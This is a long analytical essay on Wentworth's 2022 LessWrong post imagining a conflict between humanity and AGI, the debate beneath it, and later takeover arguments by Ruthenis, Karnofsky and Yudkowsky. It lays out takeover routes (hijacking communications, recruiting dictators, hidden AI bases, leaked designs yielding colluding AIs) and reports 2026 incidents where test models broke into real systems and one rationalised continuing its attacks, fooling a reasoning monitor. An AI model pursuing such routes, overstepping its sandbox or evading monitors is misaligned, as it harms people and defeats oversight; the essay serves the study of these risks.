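# John Wentworth's "What Would a Fight Between Humanity and AGI Look Like?"

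## The post and the discussion beneath it

"What Would a Fight Between Humanity and AGI Look Like?" is an essay that the AI researcher John Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 April 2022. It takes about three minutes to read. Wentworth tries to picture a conflict between people and an AI somewhat smarter than they are. He thinks it would be bewildering. Odd things would happen, then terrible things, and people would work out the connection afterwards, if at all. The essay has 20 comments and 112 points from readers' votes, a modest success on a forum where another post from the same day has 698 points.

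LessWrong began in 2009 as Eliezer Yudkowsky's site about how to reason well, and has since become one of the main places where people argue about whether AI will kill everyone. Wentworth, who posts there as johnswentworth, works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. The April essay is lighter than most of his writing, which is theoretical and often about whether very different minds would arrive at the same concepts.

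AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. People on the forum worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the future and humans cannot reverse it. Much depends on how quickly AI improves. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability within days or months, while a slow takeoff lasts years. Much also depends on whether anyone notices the danger in advance. The standard worry is a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against humans once it expects to succeed.

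The mood on LessWrong that spring was grim. In March many readers had shared a short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in which an AI emerges from an ordinary research project, escapes onto the internet and takes over the world. The story included links to real machine learning papers. At the start of April Yudkowsky posted an essay arguing that humanity would almost certainly fail at alignment and should at least try to "die with dignity". On 4 April Google announced a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Over the next day or so, one member asked whether the world should temporarily stop making graphics chips, and another asked why the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction from AI so *low*. Members were also following the war in Ukraine, which Russia had invaded six weeks earlier, and this is why the comments mention Vladimir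 Putin.

### What Wentworth wrote

Wentworth starts by saying that he doesn't really expect a fight. When he imagines humanity against a moderately superhuman AGI, he mostly imagines the AGI wiping people out overnight. The essay considers what happens if humanity instead proves tougher than he thought and the AGI doesn't immediately "foom", the forum's slang for a very fast takeoff. A reader who skips the first paragraph could easily mistake the essay for a forecast.

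Wentworth does not explain who built the AGI, what its goals are, what hardware it runs on or how the hostilities began. The other side is "humanity", with no humans fighting for the AGI, an assumption that several commenters challenged.

The first of Wentworth's three stories is about a game of laser tag he once played against someone extremely good at it. This player would shoot, disappear before anyone had turned round, then circle behind and shoot again. When Wentworth retreated, the player was already heading for the place he was retreating to, and when he tried to set an ambush, the player saw where he was going and popped up somewhere else. Wentworth felt as if he was being hit from all directions by someone he could never find. He connects this to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea in American military doctrine that comes from the Air Force officer John Boyd. A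 fighter who gets through that cycle faster than the opponent is "inside" the opponent's loop, and the slower side, in this case Wentworth, keeps reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

Winning this kind of fight takes noticing things, keeping track of them, predicting the opponent and deciding quickly. Wentworth expects even a fairly weak AGI to be very good at all of that. He has a point about speed, since a computer can run through those steps far faster than a committee of generals. But an AGI and a national army would differ in almost everything, whereas laser tag players have the same gun and much the same body, so skill is nearly the only thing that can differ between them.

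In the second story, a medieval lord goes to war with someone who knows slightly more technology than he does, namely gunpowder. The technologist digs a hole, stretches a cloth over it, heaps old dung on the cloth and runs water through the heap to dissolve the nitrates in it. Then he removes the cloth and dung, adds coal and brimstone (sulphur), and stirs. The lord can't tell this apart from a shaman's ceremony. He may be uneasy about weird things in general, but he has no reason to think the dung is more dangerous than anything else going on at the time, until the mixture explodes.

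This is the better of the two analogies. The lord has soldiers and the technologist has only a pit of dung, so the lord could have won at any time before the explosion. His greater force is useless to him because he doesn't know when to use it. Someone who says "we could just bomb the data centre" has to explain how people would know when to do it. The story is less convincing about what happens after the explosion. One explosion doesn't win a war, and in Europe it took well over a century to get from the first recipes for gunpowder to cannon that could reliably knock down a castle. Wentworth's technologist has the advantage of knowing what gunpowder can lead to, but he would still need foundries to make cannon and a lot of dung to make gunpowder.

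The third story combines the other two, and it's the part people remember. The AGI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a room with very precise temperature control. A few days later, a civil war breaks out in Brazil. Then a flu kills two million people, most of them among the two million people best at handling emergencies. Nobody spots the pattern for a while, because first responders always catch more than their share of disease. A BuzzFeed article eventually traces the Brazilian war back to a meme about the puppy and the cupcakes, but the article is half a joke and nobody takes it seriously. By then, the Antarctic ice cap has also just melted.

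The ice cap is a distraction from the more important sign, a sudden shift in the mix of nitrogen isotopes in algae blooms, which the mainstream news never reported. Every front page is still about Antarctica when the corn crop starts to fail and the number of people the world can feed drops by 70% overnight.

The story is comic but careful. The cupcakes, like the dung heap, are an action whose purpose nobody outside the AGI could guess. The flu removes the people who would have organised a response to everything that follows, and it has an innocent explanation. The melting ice works like the laser tag player's trick of making everyone look at where the last shot came from. Nobody ever gets to declare war, because by the time people understand one disaster they are already in the next. Wentworth says outright that the danger would not be "obvious and salient and scary", and gives a swarm of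 killer drones as an example of what it would not look like. Films about wars against machines usually show the drone kind, in which people know that they are at war and with whom.

Wentworth argues that an AGI's most likely advantages would be speed of thought and better technology, and that people facing these advantages would feel confused. He gives reasons for both claims, though the reasons are analogies. He gives no reason to think that anyone could start a civil war with a meme about a puppy, but he doesn't need to, because the meme only illustrates the kind of thing that would happen. He couldn't use the AGI's actual plan as his example, since his point is that people can't foresee it.

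Still, some things in the example would take enormous amounts of energy however clever the AGI was. The Antarctic ice sheet weighs about 2.4 × 10^19 kilograms, and melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334,000 joules even if it is already at the melting point. Melting the whole sheet would therefore take about 8 × 10^24 joules, which is about thirteen thousand years of humanity's present energy use, or a year and a half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AGI that can use that much energy on a distraction is far more than moderately superhuman, and it hardly needs the corn to fail. The seas would rise by nearly sixty metres, so the distraction alone would drown most of the world's great ports. Wentworth is obviously joking about the ice cap, but the joke makes the AGI much stronger than the one he set out to describe, so some of the fear a reader takes from the example may come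 from that added power rather than from the AGI's ability to outsmart people.

Wentworth ends by repeating that he actually expects humanity to lose overnight. He thinks imagining a fight is still useful because it informs other intuitions about deception, military uses of weak AI, and how much intelligence matters in strategy. The essay mostly supports this limited claim. Later in 2022, Holden Karnofsky and Yudkowsky each argued at length about the separate question of whether an AGI would win.

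### What the commenters objected to

Hardly anyone in the comments thought humanity would do well. The quarrel was mostly about whether "a fight" is the right thing to picture.

One commenter was surprised that anyone would expect a fight at all, since fighting wastes resources the AI could use. In this commenter's version, the AI first takes over the world's computers, which have plenty of security holes, and then misleads everyone at once. Suppose the news and all your friends, whom you mostly reach by phone and computer, tell you that the mayor has lost the job over a scandal and been replaced. The police have heard the same thing, so they arrest the old mayor. A government exists because people agree that it does, and an AI that controls all their communications can change what they agree on. Many people would realise that a manipulative AI was at work, so the AI would tell everyone that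 the people resisting it were its agents. Where it needed force, it would use people who had few scruples or whom it could fool. Eventually it would make part of the population build robot factories and would kill the rest. The commenter adds that all this is slow, and that an AI able to make self-replicating nanomachines in a day would do that instead.

The part about the mayor is clever, and it's more specific about mechanism than anything in Wentworth's essay. But the comment assumes the hardest step when it says that taking over all the computers "shouldn't be too hard". Everything afterwards depends on the AI having done this so thoroughly that people can't compare notes over a channel it doesn't control. Many people in a town hall also know the mayor personally. The comment is not a very strong objection to Wentworth, since he too expects no fight and his third story contains no battles.

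Another commenter thought that a smart AGI would avoid a physical war, where it would be at a disadvantage. AGI depends on electric grids and the internet more than people do, and wars tend to wreck both. Its advantage is in thinking, so fighting physically would be like a genius agreeing to settle a quarrel with a dunce in a boxing ring. If humanity did unite to force a physical war, by switching off the grid and attacking the data centres, the AGI could do damage but would struggle to win. It would therefore be sensible for an AGI never to give humanity a reason to unite. The commenter thought this would be easy, because people like to side with whoever is rich and powerful. Any remaining war would look like counter-terrorism, with the AGI and its human allies protecting themselves from the few people they had failed to persuade.

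This objection seriously weakens the third story. Wentworth's AGI kills the people who are good in emergencies and then starves most of the rest, but somebody has to keep the power stations running in the meantime. Either the AGI already has robots that can do the work, in which case it is far beyond moderately superhuman, or it is killing people it depends on. Wentworth could answer that his AGI would have foreseen this problem. It would have, but then it would presumably have chosen a different plan that starved fewer people and kept more of them as customers.

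A commenter called Dagon described such a plan. Unless takeoff is extraordinarily fast, Dagon argued, nobody will recognise the conflict as humanity against AI, because it will look like one group of humans, with AI help, against the laws and customs that other humans prefer. In this scenario, a company's AI gets so good at gathering resources that the company seems powerful and rather indifferent to its customers. When people try to rein it in, it lobbies and advertises so well that it ends up with more power. The AI doesn't mind that nobody knows it is in charge, since it only wants to achieve its goals. Many people would help it, some knowingly, and some of those would believe they were helping humanity. Dagon suggested that this may already be happening, since a driven AI and a very successful corporation are hard to tell apart from outside.

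Two other comments supported Dagon. In one, someone who had recently run machine learning research at a "data-driven" company described trying to replace human decisions with models at every level of the business. Each replacement made more money with less human work, so the company kept going without anyone there having to be deceived or beaten in a fight, and it was soon spending more on models and data than on wages. The other comment linked to the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who had compared corporations to alien invaders in 2010.

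The comparison supports Dagon less than it seems to. If corporations are a kind of artificial agent, then people have lived alongside such agents for centuries, and have taxed them and sometimes broken them up. Dagon would have to say that AI makes corporations much better at resisting this. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on the AI's ability, and the corporation is mostly a disguise. Dagon's objection to Wentworth's division of the conflict into humanity and AGI is stronger. If many humans have good reasons to want the AI to succeed, "humanity" is not one of the two sides. Thane Ruthenis devoted a 2023 post to this point.

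Another comment described a more sinister version of the disguise. An AI might deliberately create competitors by leaking its design to other countries and companies. Each group of humans would then need its own AI as protection against the others, and each would hand over more control to keep up. People would be reluctant to switch off a helpful AI on mere suspicion while hostile ones were attacking. Once the AIs held enough power, humans would discover that the AIs had been colluding all along, and the treacherous turn would follow.

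The first half of this is unpleasantly believable, because the incentive to hand over control would exist whether or not any AI had planned it. The collusion is much less believable. If a rival steals a finished model, the copy will have the same goals as the original, and the two might well cooperate. But if the rival gets only the design and trains a new model from scratch, the new AI may have different goals and no reason to keep the secret. The AI that leaked the information would be risking everything on the rival running a copy rather than training a new model.

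Most of these scenarios depend on people being easy to manipulate, and one commenter thought it wide open whether they are. Hitler took over a large part of the world's resources chiefly by talking to people, so perhaps an AI needn't be much smarter than a human to do the same. On the other hand, we remember Hitler because he succeeded. Many would-be dictators with similar gifts failed, and luck accounted for much of the difference. An AI might have to be far more persuasive than any human has ever been to take over *reliably*.

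Someone brought up Putin, whose propaganda about Ukraine seemed improvised and fell apart on inspection, with its claim that a Jewish president was a Nazi, and yet was working remarkably well. The replies took this apart quickly. Putin had been in power for over twenty years and already had a large, loyal following. The mystery is how a program with the job of raising Google's share price gets to be president of Russia in the first place, and propaganda from the Kremlin tells us nothing about that. Another reply doubted that Putin could get Russians to make enormous sacrifices, and pointed to his hurry to deny that conscripts were fighting. (That September he called up 300,000 reservists, so he could get rather more than the reply supposed.)

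The replies have the better argument about Putin, and the point about luck is even stronger. Its weakness is that it is based on one attempt per dictator. An AI could run thousands of small attempts at influence, keep the ones that worked and drop the rest. Such an operation wouldn't depend much on luck, but it would depend on the failures going unnoticed.

A more technical objection came from a commenter who expected an AGI to be relatively good at broad technical subjects and relatively bad at long-term predictions about people, because much about people can't be observed directly. Evolution selects animals on how they do over their whole lives, so humans have good instincts about things that unfold over years, especially other humans. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little at a time to reduce its errors, usually on short stretches of data. In the terms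 of Wentworth's story, there would be fewer puppies and cupcakes for each melted ice cap. The objection refines the essay's argument by separating two abilities that the essay treats as one.

The reply was that an AGI can learn about people by reading, without living with them. Developers were already training models on textbooks, scientific papers, Wikipedia and people's personal stories from Reddit. The first commenter answered by listing some things in the room that nobody learns about from books, including a door, a flask and some honey, and added that practice teaches things words leave out. That is true of things like honey, but much less true of office politics, which people have written about throughout recorded history. The reply holds up on this point. The commenter had already admitted that an AI might simply copy its long-term understanding from humans, and the language models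 of the following years did get most of their knowledge from human text.

In a related exchange, one participant pointed out that an AGI that had developed in a sufficiently different virtual world would find people as baffling as they found it. Others replied that the advantage goes to whichever side understands the other first, because it can then get inside the other's OODA loop. They added that an AGI would have an enormous amount of material about humans, while humans have almost no experience of AGI. The participant answered that this is true only because nobody has tried to build safely different environments, and that somebody should fund an attempt. This proposal for training AI would weaken Wentworth's scenario if developers adopted it, but they went on training their models on the internet.

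The most practical comment focused on the period before a moderately superhuman misaligned AGI exists. The commenter argued that this period deserves more attention because we are in deep trouble once such an AGI exists. Before then, an AGI that is slower or less intelligent than people might underestimate them and try a deception too early, or people might respond to the first crazy event by shutting down the data centres faster than the AGI expected. The commenter suggested that people who work on AI governance should prepare an off switch for cloud computing, with clear rules for when to use it.

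Forum members call an incident like that a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that alerts people to a larger danger. Wentworth's third story is almost a list of warning shots that alert nobody, and he gives no reason to think the early ones would be any clearer. As with the medieval lord and the dung heaps, someone has to specify in advance which signs justify turning off the cloud. But the commenter is relying on the AGI to make mistakes, and although Wentworth's AGI never makes one, a weaker system surely would. Preparing the switch takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, and nothing in the essay counts against it.

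### The list of January 2025

Wentworth returned to the subject in a January 2025 comment listing ways AI could drive humanity extinct without scheming playing a central role. Scheming is when an AI hides its real goals and pretends to cooperate until it can act on them. In one scenario, the AGIs behave like a colonising civilisation, and many humans ally and trade with them.

The ending is as bad as in 2022, and there is still no united human army. But the AGI of 2022 is a single hidden opponent whose actions make no sense to anyone, and its victims fail to resist because they can't tell what is going on. People who trade with a coloniser know it is there, and they deal with it because each deal looks good to whoever is making it. They could go on making such deals even if they understood everything. This kind of takeover is much closer to what Dagon and the critic of physical war described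 under the original post than to the puppy and the cupcakes.

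## Whether people would recognise the conflict and unite

Dagon expected the conflict to look like a powerful company getting its way. Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer on alignment, went further in a December 2023 post called "'Humanity vs. AGI' Will Never Look Like 'Humanity vs. AGI' to Humanity". Ruthenis was answering people who compare each side's resources and cite humanity's nuclear weapons, and argued that the weapons are no use if people never agree on where to aim them.

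### Ruthenis's argument

Ruthenis begins with how people respond to unclear signs of danger. A whiff of smoke may mean a fire or just a neighbour's bad cooking, and an odd feeling in the chest is probably nothing. Calling an ambulance needlessly is embarrassing, and Ruthenis thinks people feel the fear of embarrassment more sharply than a vague fear of death. So they look concerned and do something moderate.

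An AGI could sustain that doubt. It would have a respectable reason for everything it acquired, and it would stay useful to somebody, so people would always have to weigh the certain harm of switching it off against the possible harm of leaving it on. Even people who were 90% sure that it was hostile would hesitate. Ruthenis thinks a whole society acts only when it is nearer 99% sure, and that it would become that sure only if the AGI blundered very badly, or just before the end.

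Humanity might not fight back as one, because the world has no common government. An AGI could make itself valuable to particular companies, movements or groups of voters. If its existence became a partisan issue in the United States, Ruthenis remarks, about half the country's politicians would be on its side at once. Failing that, it could offer a dictator or a terrorist group advice in exchange for shelter, and someone would accept. In comments written before the post, Ruthenis described the likely result as a political and legal struggle lasting years, with large groups trying to shut the AI down and a smaller group protecting it. Ruthenis already counts that as a defeat for humanity, because only the AI would be getting better at the struggle.

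Much of this requires no cleverness from the AI. People hesitate when they see smoke even if nobody is trying to delay them, and countries already disagree about many things.

Only an extraordinary AI could "never" make an unmistakably hostile move. Suppose a takeover takes 200 separate moves, and each has a 1% chance of looking unmistakably hostile. The AI's chance of making all 200 without a slip is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To raise that to 90%, it would have to cut the risk to about one in 1,900 per move. The numbers are invented, but Ruthenis says that an AGI only slightly smarter than people would be enough, and this one would also have to be far more careful than any person. Ruthenis could answer that a slip needn't ruin the takeover, since people will explain it away.

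Hiding the conflict also requires the AI to be patient. A commenter under the post asked why an AI would hide it, since doing so takes time and rules out the most direct attacks. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next year can't spend ten years befriending dictators. People will recognise the conflict if the AI attacks openly while it is weak, but their recognising it hardly matters if the AI is strong enough to win anyway. Ruthenis's argument therefore applies best to an AI that is too weak to win by force but secure enough to wait, which may describe many possible AIs but not all.

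Stopping an AI also doesn't always require everyone to cooperate. The Allies beat Germany without Sweden or Switzerland. If an AI runs only in one company's data centres, either the company or the government of the country they are in can switch it off. Disunity becomes a much bigger problem once copies are running in several countries, because a single refusal to shut down a copy then keeps the AI running.

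### Moves before the AGI exists

Seth Ahrenbach accepted nearly all of Ruthenis's argument, but replied that an AGI that doesn't exist yet can't respond to anything, so people have an unknown number of free moves, including delaying it. Ahrenbach suggested chips that stop after a set amount of computation and resume only when someone enters a key, and a treaty requiring every chipmaker to build them.

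Ahrenbach also proposed a deterrent in which developers would make the AGI care above all about one thing, such as its own survival or a painting of a trash can on the Moon, and a group of people would hold switches to destroy that thing if they suspected a takeover. Ahrenbach noticed that the AGI might kidnap these people, keep them alive in comas and kill everyone else. A worse problem is that developers who could reliably make an AGI care most about a painting would have solved much of the alignment problem, and could presumably choose a better goal. Ahrenbach's answer is that a simple preference is easier to instil than good values, which people can't agree on anyway. That's probably true, but it doesn't mean anyone knows how to instil a simple preference.

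A more modest idea, and the best in the post, is that people should announce in advance that they will treat an AGI's attempt to remove a particular safeguard as strong evidence of hostility. This directly addresses the problem of ambiguity, because people decide what counts as an alarm before anyone has a reason to explain it away. Ahrenbach expects that the AGI would offer to solve some important problem if people removed the safeguard, and that they would be very tempted to accept.

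The treaty is less plausible because it requires the cooperation that Ruthenis thinks people can't manage, and requires it earlier, when there is less evidence to persuade anyone.

### The case that people would notice

One commenter in Ruthenis's earlier discussion agreed that humanity isn't a single actor but expected plenty of alarms, especially from safety incidents. The commenter pointed out that the public had already been frightened by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which wasn't capable of taking over. The commenter also argued that people are ready to believe in this threat because they know many stories about the end of the world. They expected wide support for very severe restrictions, but worried that the restrictions might outlast the reasons for them. Ruthenis replied that public opinion doesn't change policy immediately, particularly if the AI has some companies and politicians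 on its side.

The commenter who wanted an off switch for cloud computing expects a weaker AI to get caught first, as do people who hope for a warning shot. A specific incident with a victim is harder to dismiss than an argument. Everyone also knows that everyone else has heard about it, which helps if people were holding back for fear of looking hysterical. But someone has to notice the incident and trace it to an AI, and the response has to be one that would also work against a stronger AI.

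### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face saw straight away that something was wrong, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that it went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack on 16 July, and the public learned what had happened from OpenAI's explanation on 21 July.

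Many people called this a warning shot, though they disagreed about what it warned of. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* for the Associated Press, quoted Nate Soares, who has argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares wanted the world to stop making AIs smarter, while the head of an AI governance company wanted more thorough testing before release. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real danger was self-serving hype that pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which was the victim of the attack, called for compulsory public reporting of such attacks but, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, stopped short of backing a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security throttle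 or shut down an out-of-control model.

This is close to what Ruthenis predicted, and the disagreement arose without an AI stirring it up. But the harm was limited, and people may agree faster about something that kills people.

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three break-ins by its own Claude models. A longer Anthropic assessment in September added a fourth. In all four cases the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected. One model put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. A third broke into outside accounts and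 stopped after identifying them as real, though in most reruns it continued.

The fourth break-in is the most useful for judging whether people would notice, because it happened in January 2026 and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Observers described the Hugging Face attack as the first real loss of control, unaware that a Claude model had broken into outside systems six months earlier. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed this case, which came to light while staff were gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

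Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they had done, coordinated, or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. This is reassuring about their motives, but it is worrying that they went unnoticed for seven months without hiding anything. A more capable AI that wanted to hide would presumably go unnoticed for longer. However, people did find what had happened once they looked in the right place, and companies that have had such a scare will look sooner.

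They will probably use AI to look, because nobody can read 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This is fine as long as Claude has no interest in protecting itself.

The malicious software case also shows how well an innocent explanation can work. The model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely took this at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September its researchers had rerun the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, and the model mostly kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. They also found that a new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning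 that nothing real was at stake.

Ruthenis imagined an AGI that would always have a plausible excuse. Mythos 5 had an excuse that a monitor accepted, as did its own developer for some weeks, though the model apparently had no plan to deceive them. But the excuse didn't hold up under closer examination, and monitors that block dangerous actions in real time reliably caught the same behaviour.

### Recruiting human help

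Ruthenis's AGI also needs people to support it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can persuade people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, someone in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it for about 15 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AIs moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

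The AIs' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, which makes it less likely that people would see through a dishonest AI. But five to ten months later the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people would have to stay convinced for longer than that to shield an AI from the authorities.

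A chatbot with a hidden agenda was much less persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

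This is a problem for any scenario in which an AI slowly and secretly wins over the public. If it argues openly, people know that someone is trying to persuade them and can decline the conversation. The AI could get round this by arguing openly while pretending to be a person. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich used AI accounts to do this on Reddit. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of real users, sometimes by inventing a life story, such as a career as a trauma counsellor. Linch still rates AI persuasion overall as somewhere between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's, because its effects in the world look small. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence that it works outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence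 agency can buy it.

The experiments measure how far an AI moves the average person, but a takeover may not require the average person's help. If one in 100,000 of a hundred million users would do whatever an AI asked, it would have a thousand helpers, and no study of a few thousand people would detect them. An AI can also pay people. Ruthenis's dictator shelters the AGI as part of a deal, not because it persuaded him with an argument, and a persuasion experiment can't show how many dictators would accept such a deal.

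### Political division

On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where the Hugging Face break-in came up repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that the senators split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. A senator can believe everything the witnesses say about rogue AI and still refuse to slow down unless China does too, so clearer evidence of danger may not bring agreement.

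The November midterm elections fit less well with Ruthenis's prediction that about half the politicians would take the AI's side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million coming from supporters of light regulation and $44.4 million from their opponents. All 11 candidates targeted by two of the opposing groups lost. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. However, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside such local contests, and the Democrats won by so much that some of the 11 would probably have lost anyway. The candidates also didn't have a superhuman AI helping with their campaigns.

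The data centre votes suggest that people can get in an AI's way without recognising any conflict. A hostile AGI would need data centres, and voters can block one because of the noise or the electricity bill, without thinking about AGI at all. The ambiguity Ruthenis describes would not stop them, but an AI that badly wanted a data centre might win them over by offering to pay the whole town's electricity bills.

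## Whether an AGI could win, and whether it would need to fight

People could see an AGI coming, unite against it and still lose. Wentworth largely assumed they would. Two months after his post, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky each tried to show why humanity would lose, but they disagreed about how intelligent the AI would have to be to win.

### Winning by numbers, or by intelligence

Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought human-level ability would be enough for an AI to win. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that around 2036 a company builds an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely. Because training a model takes far more computation than running it, he estimated that the company could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than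 a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The estimate implies that training uses as much computation as running a single copy for several hundred million years. Developers have since found that models do better when they think at length before answering, which increases the computation each copy needs. But even if Karnofsky's figure is a hundred times too high, the copies, which don't sleep, would still outnumber the people in the US armed forces.

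People can still switch off AIs that run on a company's servers, so the copies need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". At first they behave well, and companies use them everywhere, perhaps to run robots and military drones. Then some of them use persuasion, money or threats to get people to rent servers and buildings in their own names. Others exploit security holes in a company's computers and fake evidence that they are doing the company's work, or offer to help a government in return for protection. Once they have a base, they make money, build weapons and sell robots with hidden back doors. By the time people understand what the base is for, attacking it may look as unattractive as invading a small country that has a good army.

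None of this requires exceptional intelligence. Criminals often rent property under other people's names, and Anthropic took seven months to notice one of its own models' break-ins. Karnofsky's main assumption is that the AIs work together. He assumes this from the start because he only wants to show what would happen if they did, and he says that a balance of power between many AIs is no comfort if they all take the same side.

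Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who is fairly optimistic about it, doubts that they would. In the comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post sharing a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, he argued that the ability needed to take over the world rises as everyone's technology improves. A gun doesn't make you powerful if everyone else has one. Likewise, a few hundred million hostile copies are much less frightening if other companies' AIs are guarding the banks and power stations. Karnofsky's argument is therefore most worrying if one company is far ahead and most AIs are copies of its model.

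In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky considered a much smarter AI, a superintelligence far more capable than any human. He claimed that it would not need a long campaign. Given some ordinary way of affecting the world, such as internet access, it would soon have technology that freed it from depending on people, and everyone would die at about the same moment. Humanity would therefore have to get alignment right on the first try that mattered, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

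Yudkowsky argues that AI needn't stall at the human level, and cites AlphaZero, a program that overtook all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go is an unusually easy case, because a computer can simulate it perfectly, so AlphaZero could play millions of games without any physical experiments. Nobody can perfectly simulate the physical world, so finding out whether a new physical technology works takes experiments, equipment and time. Yudkowsky would answer that a smarter mind learns more from each experiment. That is surely true, but nobody knows whether it would need a tenth as many experiments or a millionth, and his conclusion depends heavily on the answer.

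In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith says that the classic arguments about AI risk rely on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. If it couldn't, he says, its decision would be much more complicated, because it would have to consider what it would lose by trying.

### Who keeps the lights on

An AGI that fought a physical war could lose its electricity, as a critic of that approach pointed out under Wentworth's post. Power stations need crews, fuel and spare parts from factories all over the world. In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant predicted that after a war violent enough to disempower humanity, the grid would fail within days and the AI's robots within weeks or months. On this view, the difficult part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that the AI no longer needs humans, and killing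 them is comparatively easy.

The other participant asked readers to imagine that everyone has died, leaving one brilliant AI on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar cells last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades. The robots can scavenge chips from every street and vastly more from the data centres, and each one can run another copy of the AI. Eventually the copies build a crude chip industry, using machines that are far slower but much simpler than those in commercial factories. The sceptic hadn't realised that the AI was off the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

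Perhaps the sceptic conceded too quickly. A powerful data-centre chip draws about 700 watts, and a rooftop solar panel averages about 70 watts over day and night, so one chip needs ten panels and a large battery. Any suburban street can supply that. But if the AI needs a thousand chips working together, the two robots would have to move ten thousand panels, plus cooling equipment and a fast network. The story works only if a brilliant AI can run on very little hardware. That may well become true, but an early AGI will probably be big and inefficient.

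A sensible AI would avoid all this by waiting. People are already trying to automate factories, mines and power stations, and an AI that behaved itself would get a self-sufficient robot economy without having to scavenge for anything. The sceptic expected a successful takeover to look like this, and compared it to Stalin's. Stalin made alliances inside a state that already had an army and an industrial base, and was willing to take his time.

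An AI's dependence on people for its physical needs delays a takeover but doesn't rule one out. The delay still matters a lot because, while an AI needs people to run the power stations, an escaped copy can't do much by itself and developers have time to test, restrict and replace their models.

### Brains against brawn

To get a feel for how much of a head start people would need, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, with some of its pieces missing. titotal is an ordinary club-level player at best, with an estimated rating of 1100 against Stockfish's 3549. Those ratings imply that titotal would win about one in 1.3 million games on equal terms.

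With Stockfish playing without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by playing safe and swapping pieces at every chance. With two bishops missing, the score was about even. With a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one. With a knight missing, titotal lost every time.

titotal was answering the argument that you simply can't expect to beat a much smarter opponent, and the experiment disposes of it. An amateur can beat a superhuman player, given an extra queen. But the size of the advantage you need turns out to depend on the opponent's training as well as its strength. Stockfish expects its opponent to find the best reply, so it doesn't bother much with traps that only a human would fall into. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, specifically to play humans from a losing position.

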